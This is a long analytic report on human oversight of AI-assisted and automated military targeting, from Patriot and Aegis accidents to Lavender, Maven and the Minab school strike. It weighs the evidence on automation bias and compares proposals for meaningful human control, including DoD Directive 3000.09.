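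### What reviewers checked, and for how long

Abraham's sources said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it was a man's, because the militant groups had no women in their armed wings. One source described himself as a mere stamp of approval. The sources also said the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand, found about 90% correct, and then let officers rely on the list without examining the underlying intelligence.

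If that rate held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 were not militants. Checking for women would catch only some of these mistakes. If one in ten of the people wrongly marked was a woman, the check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 men, all of whom the reviewers could have approved even if they did the check perfectly.

A proper check would have taken far more staff. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 working hours. At half an hour per name, 50 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. An army that wants a long list quickly either needs that many analysts or has to accept a shallower review.

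The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' summary of them, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84% correctly. In the same Bloomberg investigation, an American operator said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds.

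| Figure | Who supplied it | Dispute or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Maven: 60% of objects correct, 84% for analysts | Pentagon data, via Bloomberg | Measures recognition of objects, not whether a target is lawful, and may be out of date |
| Maven: up to 80 targets an hour | One American operator, to Bloomberg | A personal estimate, not a measured average |
| Gospel: 100 new targets a day in May 2021, against 50 a year before | Aviv Kochavi, who then led the Israeli army | He was praising the system, and a new target isn't necessarily an approved one |
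| Lavender: 37,000 people marked | Officers, to Abraham | The army denies that it has a system for identifying militants |
| Lavender: about 20 seconds per name | Officers, to Abraham | The army says analysts examine each target independently |
| Lavender: about 90% correct | Officers, describing an internal check | The army hasn't published the check or its definition of a militant |

The Maven and Lavender percentages can't be compared, because recognising a tank in a photograph is a different task from inferring that someone belongs to an armed group. The Pentagon's figure also doesn't separate missed targets from false ones. Missing a tank may be a military problem, but it doesn't endanger civilians. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

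No approval rate for any of the three systems appears to be public. This is a serious gap, though an approval rate would mean little without knowing how accurate the software is. If 90% of recommendations are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 90%. If reviewers instead approve 99%, at least 9 of every 100 recommendations are wrong but approved, because only 90 of the 99 can be right. In general, the share wrongly approved is at least the approval rate minus the share that is correct, and it is higher if reviewers also rejected some correct recommendations.

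### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using Maven.

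The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so this account relies mainly on officials who spoke to the press. They attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

The evidence for outdated intelligence is the strongest, because satellite images support it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes images from 2013 in which the school and a Revolutionary Guard base share a compound, and later images in which a fence has appeared. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that a playground and separate entrances had been visible for years. American databases still listed the site as a Guard facility.

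According to Chennamkulath, some analysts noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It is unclear whether the people who approved the strike could have seen that note. If they couldn't, the fault lies with whoever maintained the database. If the note was in the target's file, a few more minutes of reading might have saved the school.

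**Reliance on AI.** EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's sources also blame people, not AI. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but the accounts can both be true, because software that passes on a wrong database entry will recommend a wrong target without malfunctioning. It isn't publicly known whether Maven only passed on the entry or also examined the site with image recognition and missed the playground.

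David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, but it reveals little about the quality of the decision. Semafor notes that specialists can compare old and new satellite images of a site, and that nobody has established whether anyone asked for such a comparison at Minab. A reviewer who had only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it.

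The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had located the intended target wrongly, that the databases meant to catch such errors didn't have the embassy's current address, and that an officer's doubts hadn't stopped the strike. The mistake at Minab might therefore have happened without Maven. The software may have reduced the chance that someone would look again, because planners who spend only minutes on a target have fewer opportunities to notice a mistake.

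#### The state of the inquiry

In March the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the findings were still secret when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

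Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes a possible check in which software compares each target with a public service such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. This could have helped at Minab, because a public map doesn't depend on the military's own database. If the check had flagged one in twenty of the first day's 1,000 targets, reviewers would have had about 50 to examine. They would also have needed the authority to delay a strike until they had finished.

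### Which air defence lessons apply

Of the problems seen in earlier systems, missing context carries over most directly to software that recommends targets. In 2003 nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait about the false tracks seen in Jordan. At Minab, some analysts apparently knew what had changed, but the main database didn't show it. In both cases the armed forces had information that could have prevented the mistake, but it didn't reach the people who needed it.

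Trust is also an issue with this software, and its role is as hard to assess as it was in the Tornado case. A reviewer who accepts the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" may believe it too readily, as people did in experiments on automation bias, or may have nothing to check it against. Training in scepticism would help in the first case, but in the second the reviewer needs a recent photograph.

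Planners can have much more time to check a fixed site than an air defence crew, which may have only seconds because a missile is coming towards it. The school in Minab was a fixed site and had been separate from the base for about ten years. If planners had a month to prepare the first 1,000 targets, seventeen analysts working eight hours a day could have spent about four hours on each. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. If so, for fixed sites the shortage of time results largely from decisions about staffing and pace, which commanders can change.

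Some planned strikes have a deadline. A mobile launcher may drive away, and a person whom Where's Daddy has located may leave the house. Even then, the attacker can usually wait for another chance, whereas an air defence crew that wrongly holds fire against a missile may die. Armed forces can therefore reasonably demand more certainty from people who approve planned strikes than from these crews.

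Mistakes are also harder to discover. A pilot's squadron knows within hours if a Patriot battery has shot down a friendly jet, but an army may count a strike as a success when it kills a man whom software wrongly labelled a militant. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The world learned about Minab because the building was full of children, and the old database entry might still look correct if the building had been an empty clinic.

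## Working out which factors mattered across cases

Hardly anyone studies the thousands of uneventful hours around an accident. The inquiries into Patriot, Aegis and Tor crews list many things that went wrong, from silent IFF to crowded voice circuits, but they rarely record how often the same things went wrong on days when nobody fired at the wrong target.

Suppose inquiries find an inexperienced crew in nine accidents out of ten. If nine out of ten crews overall are inexperienced, inexperience made no difference. If only three out of ten are, an inexperienced crew is 21 times as likely to have an accident as an experienced one. The accident reports would look the same either way, so an analyst also has to find out how common inexperience is among crews that had no accident.

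Loss of contact with headquarters preceded both the Tornado shootdown and the destruction of Flight 752. But in April 2003, a Patriot battery that had also lost contact saw fifteen apparent missiles and held fire. Loss of contact may still matter, but nobody can estimate its effect without knowing how many crews were cut off and did not fire by mistake.

Hindsight is a separate problem. The general who commissioned the Patriot study wanted to know how the Army had got into a situation where the accidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable". Anyone who starts from that question will find causes for the accidents, but may not ask why so many other days passed without one.

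One safeguard is to rely on records from before the accident. Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of Patriot test reports and found that many of the human problems of 2003 had already begun to appear. Officials usually dismissed them as training issues that could be fixed later, and most went unfixed. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot also targeted friendly aircraft twice during a joint exercise in March 2000.

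Hindsight can affect which of these records a researcher picks, though it can't have affected their contents. The old reports presumably also contain warnings about problems that never hurt anyone. A fair test would list every warning and count how many came true.

### The Patriot error rate

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley puts Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% and says it prompted the Army to ask for his study.

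The 18% figure is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. A clean record afterwards would also be weak evidence that the rate had fallen. If the true rate had stayed at 18%, the chance of no mistakes in the next 11 engagements would still be (9/11)^11, about 11%.

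The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot units had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have given a rate of about 2%, although friendly pilots would have been no safer. The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements in which the target was friendly. The share of friendly flights that were shot at would be a better measure of the risk to pilots.

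The denominator for that has to be friendly flights exposed to the system. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of a friendly aircraft by a Patriot unit "in the millions". Multiplying the Board's figures of 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units gives 2.46 million.

| Denominator | Rate with two mistakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 American engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% |
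| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| 2.46 million possible pairs of flight and unit | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 340,000 |

The number of flights is the best published denominator, but it is too large because many flights never came near a Patriot. If only one in ten did, the rate per exposed flight would be about 1 in 2,000. The last row overstates exposure much more, since it assumes every unit could detect every flight. The ideal denominator would be the number of flights within range of a unit that was free to fire, broken down by the unit's mode. Nobody seems to have published that figure.

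An accident rate per friendly flight would suit only one of the two accidents. The computer mislabelled the Tornado, and it could have made the same mistake on any friendly flight. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a missile track that probably came from radar interference, and the opportunities for that error depend on how long radars operated close together. Calculating a separate rate for each type of accident is more accurate but leaves only one event in each category. With one event, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate is about 220 times the lower end.

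The choice of denominator also affects which remedies people consider. A rate per engagement draws attention to the decision to fire, while a rate per exposed flight also suggests reducing exposure. The Board recommended doing this with safe return corridors for aircraft, reasoning that with millions of possible observations, even a very unlikely failure could cause an accident.

### Comparing crews and services

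Rates this uncertain can't show which factor mattered. Comparing similar cases with different outcomes is more promising.

When the *Vincennes* fired at Flight 655, the captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had already judged the same aircraft harmless. Both ships faced the same aircraft, weather and general state of alert, so the comparison shows that an officer in the area could reach the right decision. But it can't show why only one captain did, because the *Sides* wasn't in a gunfight or in the aircraft's path, and it didn't have Aegis. Its captain also explained his reasoning to the inquiry after he knew the aircraft was an airliner, which may have made his judgement sound more confident than it had been.

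To isolate the effect of workload, a researcher would need to find another ship that was fighting boats when an unidentified aircraft approached, but that did not fire at the aircraft. Naval logs may record such cases.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared whole services in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer much the same range of manual and automatic modes, so the authors attribute differences in use to the two organisations.

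They describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training emphasised drills. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each object and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. On this account, the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their computer too much, while the *Vincennes* crew trusted theirs too little.

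The contrast is useful, but several other differences could explain it:

- Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave much less time than most aircraft do. An Army with the Navy's attitudes might still have chosen automatic mode.
- A Patriot van has two soldiers at the screens, while a cruiser has a room full of people. More checking by hand may simply reflect more hands.
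- The accidents happened 15 years apart, with different generations of equipment.
- The evidence consists largely of manuals and training criticisms, which describe what the services taught better than what crews did.

The Navy manual came out three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it may include lessons learned from the accident, and we can't use the manual to establish what the crew knew beforehand. Under the manual, crews who are short of time and get no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule reflects distrust of the equipment, but it doesn't protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

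The authors also write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew didn't recognise this. The official inquiry supports the weaker claim that the crew overlooked good data. Identifying the aircraft was their job, so they had no verdict from the machine to overrule. The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good.

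The *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet a month after the CSET study appeared, and the Navy published its findings a year later. Those findings considerably weaken the study's contrast between the Army and the Navy. Investigators criticised too much reliance on technology on a Navy Aegis ship, a mistake the contrast had linked to the Army. Air Force Times summarises the background as "a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment", which also resembles accounts of Patriot.

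One more accident can't settle the question. The Navy had far more automated aids in 2024 than in 1988, so its habits may have changed too. The failed equipment and rushed training are also possible explanations, and the investigators knew the outcome, which may have influenced their judgement. The findings still fit the CSET study's broader claim that organisations shape how crews use automation, but they give little support to the idea that one service trusts machines and the other trusts people.

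### Operator error or software development

The United States has often attributed accidents to operators and proposed better training. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy and develop software.

Ding starts with two established theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, because a small fault spreads before anyone works out what is happening. According to the theory of high reliability organisations, some organisations can prevent such accidents through experienced staff, a commitment to safety and a willingness to learn from failure. Ding objects that scholars have applied both theories only to what happens after a system enters service, when designers and contractors have already made many of the decisions that affect safety.

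Ding's own theory concerns feedback from users. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements first, contractors write the software, and operators see it mainly in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. He expects this to produce confusing displays and faults that appear only when people use the system in ways the developers didn't foresee.

His clearest example is a Patriot failure from 1991, when a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart. Asking crews how they used the system could have prevented the failure, but more vigilance in the van could not.

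Ding applies the theory to the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, and later investigations found problems with the navigation software. In his fourth case, which went well, the US Air Force used software from Kessel Run during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run is a unit that develops software in short cycles with frequent changes. Including a success is better than studying only accidents. But planning an airlift is very different from identifying aircraft under fire, so the development method may not explain why this case ended better.

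The two explanations overlap. Hawley, a specialist in operators, blames Patriot's design as well as its operators' training. He also reports that Army evaluators tested new Patriot software after 2003 and judged that it demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Army could close such a gap by simplifying the software or by training operators better, and calling the gap "operator error" or "a software flaw" doesn't establish which would work.

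Some evidence could separate them:

- **Errors by software version and by unit.** If mistakes rise and fall with the version, whoever is using it, the software is the likelier cause. If units with the same version differ widely, training and leadership probably matter more.
- **A crossed experiment.** Some crews would get a new display, some would get new training, some both and some neither, and all would face the same ambiguous targets.
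- **Development records.** If operators reported a problem early and the contract left no way to act on it, Ding's account gains support. If nobody could have foreseen the problem even with operators in the room, it loses some.

At present, the near misses of 2003 indicate that both the faulty software and the crews' response to it mattered. No crew could have prevented the false missile tracks, but the southern battery that reportedly checked the flight data spared the aircraft.

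### Asking Patriot soldiers

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 operators, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), the most direct study of Patriot crews since Hawley's. Each interviewee ranked eight possible problems in supervising the system by how badly they could damage a mission, with 8 as the most harmful.

An incomplete understanding of how the system works scored highest, with an average of 6.9. Trouble combining critical information scored 5.6, and not knowing what mode the system was in or what it would do next scored 4.3. Automation bias had the second-lowest score, 3.0.

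This was an opinion survey and not an experiment, so it can't show that automation bias is rare. People who trust a machine too readily may be the last to notice that they do. Slight evidence for this is that the Army's technical specialists in air defence worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues thought that people who knew the system better might be more aware of the danger, but they had too few interviews to test this. The operators they interviewed had less than three years' experience on average, compared with 13 for the trainers.

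The top-ranked answer is more informative, because soldiers can more easily notice when they don't understand something. It also fits Hawley's account of the order that led to the F/A-18 launch.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with part of each picture hidden and 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most rounds, the person then received advice and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong.

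People changed their answer 23% of the time. Those with very little background in AI switched after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, those with a little more after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Harder rounds also made people about three percentage points more likely to switch.

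The result is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. People also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, which had no time limit and nothing hidden. That is barely better than the 2.5 they would have averaged by tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, unlike a trained operator who can recognise the aircraft.

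Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where careful comparison with a guide would give the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

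Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. In trials with wrong AI advice, the estimated rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

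The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This looks doubtful, because the percentages are supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they seem to include trials in which it agreed. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 trials with any AI advice, close to the 1,592 used to calculate the percentages. If trials with agreement were included, anyone who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed was counted as rejecting its advice.

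The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is better supported, but training is only one possible explanation. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022. The cadets volunteered from a course that gave them a small bonus for taking part. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the civilians' 52%, although the adjustment should have accounted for some of that gap.

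#### When people can't check the answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher rate of deference. In the first experiment, 135 people watched a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which was random, though nobody told them that.

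When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72% of trials, but only 54% of their answers were right after the robot disagreed. They changed their minds more often when they had been unsure or thought the robot was intelligent.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, and the talking robot may itself have influenced people. The most useful difference from the aircraft task is probably that these participants had no way to check, because the mark was gone from the image, whereas the cadets could look at the wings again. The two studies count reversals differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that giving people something to check against may protect them better than warning them not to trust the machine.

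#### Soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the most realistic of the recent experiments. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of an AI system that armed forces use for targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations of the AI's output reduced this aversion.

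In a 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a researcher describes what appears to be the same work. Participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researcher found no automation bias but cautions that this is a single study.

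That is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they judge its recommendations well. Preferring human sources improves decisions only if the officers are more accurate than the software. Explanations also made people more willing to approve recommendations, which isn't obviously good. An explanation could expose a bad recommendation, but it could also persuade people to approve a wrong target. To find out, an experimenter would have to include wrong recommendations and count how many people caught them with and without the explanation.

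The finding seems to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who said that reviewers approved each of Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders accepted mattered more. But the finding and the officers' accounts could both be right. A volunteer in an experiment has no quota and no commander asking for more targets, and reviewers who personally distrusted the software might still have approved its names if they were ordered to.

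### How far volunteers can stand in for crews

Testing civilians is a poor way to estimate how often crews make mistakes. In the one direct comparison, civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often as cadets did. The cadets are more like crews, but most had never spent a night watching an empty screen, and none thought a missile was about to kill them.

The experiments may also understate automation bias because they mixed good and bad advice, while a real system may be right for weeks before it makes a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Their own experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

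Experiments are more useful for finding out whether a change helps. If a second source of information halves cadets' errors, it will probably help crews too, though perhaps less. The next step would be to run such a test in a military simulator with serving crews, long quiet periods and rare faults. Nobody has published a test for Patriot or Aegis that varies these factors one at a time.

### What the evidence supports for each factor

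A factor has strong support in the table below if it has a clear mechanism and is backed by either a calculation or a good comparison. Repeated mentions in accident reports count for less, because the same factor may be common in safe operations.

| Factor | Supporting cases and studies | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Southern Patriot battery used extra time to check; the F/A-18's batteries had almost none | Strong that a few seconds rule out a careful check. Weak that more time leads to one, since the *Stark* and *Vincennes* crews had minutes |
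| Workload | *Vincennes* in a gunfight, *Sides* not; more switching in harder experimental rounds | Moderate. The effect in the experiment was small, and the ships differed in other ways |
| Outside information | Tornado, Flight 752, Minab; less deference when people could check | Fairly strong on mechanism. No count of crews that lacked information and made no mistake |
| Interface | *Vincennes* screens without altitude; *McCain* navigation software | Moderate. Inquiries found specific faults, but no published test isolates their effect |
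| Understanding of modes | F/A-18; Patriot soldiers ranked poor understanding of the system as most harmful | Moderate for understanding the system, weaker for modes, because accounts of the F/A-18 launch differ |
| Training | Patriot and *Gettysburg* inquiries; cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians | Moderate. Several inquiries agree, but none compared accident crews with similar crews that had no accident |
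| Command climate | Patriot crews taught to trust the system; "assumed enemy" label in the Gulf; high alert in Iran | Plausible but weak. It rests on documents and testimony, and no experiment here varied it |
| Ability to abort | Ten seconds for the F/A-18; 17 seconds for Flight 752, which the operator didn't use | Strong that a late or missing abort removes the last safeguard. Weak that crews use one when they have it |
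| Area and duration | Harpy, naval mines, the Zaporizhzhia drone | Strong as a calculation of exposure. Almost no public data on real error rates |

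## Writing criteria for human judgement from the findings

Knowing that a factor mattered in past accidents isn't enough to decide what armed forces should be required to do about it. Suppose that 1% of a system's recommendations to fire are wrong, and that a human reviewer blocks half of the wrong ones but also 2% of the right ones. Over 10,000 recommendations, the reviewer prevents 50 wrong attacks and 198 justified ones. Requiring the reviewer makes sense only if a wrong attack is at least about four times as bad as blocking a justified one. That is almost certainly true of a planned strike on a building, since the attacker can usually try again the next day, but it may not be true when the target is a missile heading towards a crowded ship.

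A criterion therefore needs a premise about what human involvement is for, as well as evidence. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers legal, ethical and operational premises.

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and call off attacks that would do excessive civilian harm. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user of an autonomous weapon therefore needs "reasonable certainty" about its effects and the ability to limit them. A commander might get that certainty by relying on a careful operator or by using the weapon in an empty stretch of sea.

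An ethical premise can be more demanding. If a person should decide on every death, better sensors and emptier surroundings cannot replace that decision. Boulanin and colleagues think ethics may require extra limits, especially on weapons designed or used against people.

Criteria for human judgement also need the operational premise that weapons should do what commanders intend. The legal rules on distinction exist to protect civilians, whereas the mistaken attacks by Patriot and Phalanx all hit friendly forces. A criterion based only on those rules would cover the Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 but not the British Tornado shot down in 2003.

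The same evidence can lead to different rules, depending on the reason for requiring human judgement. There is strong evidence that a few seconds is too short for a careful check. Someone who wants to protect civilians could give operators more time or keep civilians out of the area. Someone who thinks a person must decide on each death could accept only the extra time.

### Four proposals

#### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

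For Boulanin and colleagues, the core problem is that an autonomous weapon reacts to its surroundings, so the person who activates it doesn't choose the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. They recommend combining three types of control:

- **The weapon's parameters of use:** limits on its targets, tasks, area, operating time and effects, and a way to deactivate it.
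- **The environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- **Human-machine interaction:** letting the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

The types can partly compensate for one another. A Phalanx operator has little time to intervene, but the gun has a short range, and a ship at sea may be able to keep friendly aircraft away. The framework doesn't depend on a particular technology, so it can apply to both a gun from 1980 and a drone with trained image recognition.

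The findings don't settle how much supervision a commander may give up in exchange for a clearer environment. Controls on the environment can also fail by a small margin. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace up to 32,000 feet, and Flight MH17 was shot down while flying 1,000 feet above that limit.

#### Three conditions for the operator

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts focus on the quality of the operator's judgement. They argue that an operator needs to understand the situation, know how the system makes targeting decisions and what its known weaknesses are, and be able to scrutinise its choices instead of simply trusting them.

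These conditions fit the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents well, but Bode and Watts had already studied those accidents when they wrote the conditions. The *Gettysburg* is a better test because it fired on the two American jets three years later. Its new watch didn't know about the IFF fault, the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and nobody used the information that should have identified the jets. The ship met none of the three conditions. This gives the proposal some support, although such failures are easier to find once the outcome is known.

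If an attack leaves an operator six seconds to respond, the operator cannot scrutinise much. A rule would have to specify whether the operator must then hold fire, or whether a commander can meet the conditions instead by thinking the matter through beforehand.

#### A strict default with exceptions

*What Makes Human Control Over Weapons "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) proposes strict human control as the default, which states could agree to loosen for particular weapons and uses.

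This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human involvement. A state that wanted to use the Harpy would have to explain why nobody needs to approve its target, and accepting Phalanx against missiles wouldn't commit a state to accepting it against boats.

The default would need to cover what the person approving an attack knows. If it only required approval of each attack, the attack by the *Vincennes* would meet it. Exceptions are also risky, because states are likely to ask for them for weapons they already own, regardless of their record.

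#### The American directive

The current publicly available version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of the directive's detail concerns design, testing and approval.

Some of its requirements directly address problems seen in the accidents. Controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. That would have helped the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready", apparently without realising that the computer would then fire. Systems must also give clear feedback on their own status, which the *Gettysburg*'s crew needed when IFF was failing. A weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its users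 intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions.

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before it enters development, and senior officials have to approve it again before it enters service. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.

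Phalanx fits this exemption when it fires at missiles, and Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles seems to fit it too. The exemption is understandable, since these systems have to react fast and their targets are usually unmanned. But Patriot's record doesn't suggest that defensive weapons need less scrutiny. Exempt systems still have to meet the standards for testing and human judgement.

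The directive doesn't cover mines, so it wouldn't apply to a mine like CAPTOR, which could wait months for a submarine. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out much of the software that recommends targets.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended this in 2016 because the right level changes with the circumstances. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, takes the phrase to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system, while the Just Security article argues that it doesn't require constant control. An original Harpy, which its users usually can't recall, would fail the Lieber Institute's reading but might pass Just Security's.

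Another difficulty is how specific a person's choice of target has to be. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches drones at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether that would make the attack autonomous.

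### The dispute over Phalanx and Iron Dome

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that keeps meaningful human control over weapons, but it has treated Phalanx and Iron Dome as apparently meeting that standard.

The cases support the Campaign's view of Phalanx only for some uses. The gun's simple tests suit a missile approaching over open water. They suited the Gulf less well in 1991, when USS *Jarrett*'s gun fired at a cloud of chaff and hit the battleship *Missouri*. The gun could be in the same mode with the same override in both situations, so it would make more sense to say that a particular use of Phalanx meets the standard than to say that Phalanx itself does. Too little is public about Iron Dome to test the claim.

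Bode and Watts see the acceptance of such systems as part of the problem. They argue that norms (shared ideas of what is appropriate) can arise from what armed forces repeatedly do, without states debating or agreeing on them. As missiles became faster, designers automated one task after another and left operators to supervise. Each change could seem reasonable, but together they made it normal for an operator to have only a few seconds to decide and little to check. People can then point to these weapons as proof that such a small role is acceptable.

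Patriot's history fits this argument well. The Army advised against the automatic mode in 1984 but had made it the default by 2002. The directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems may be another example, since it turned a familiar practice into written policy.

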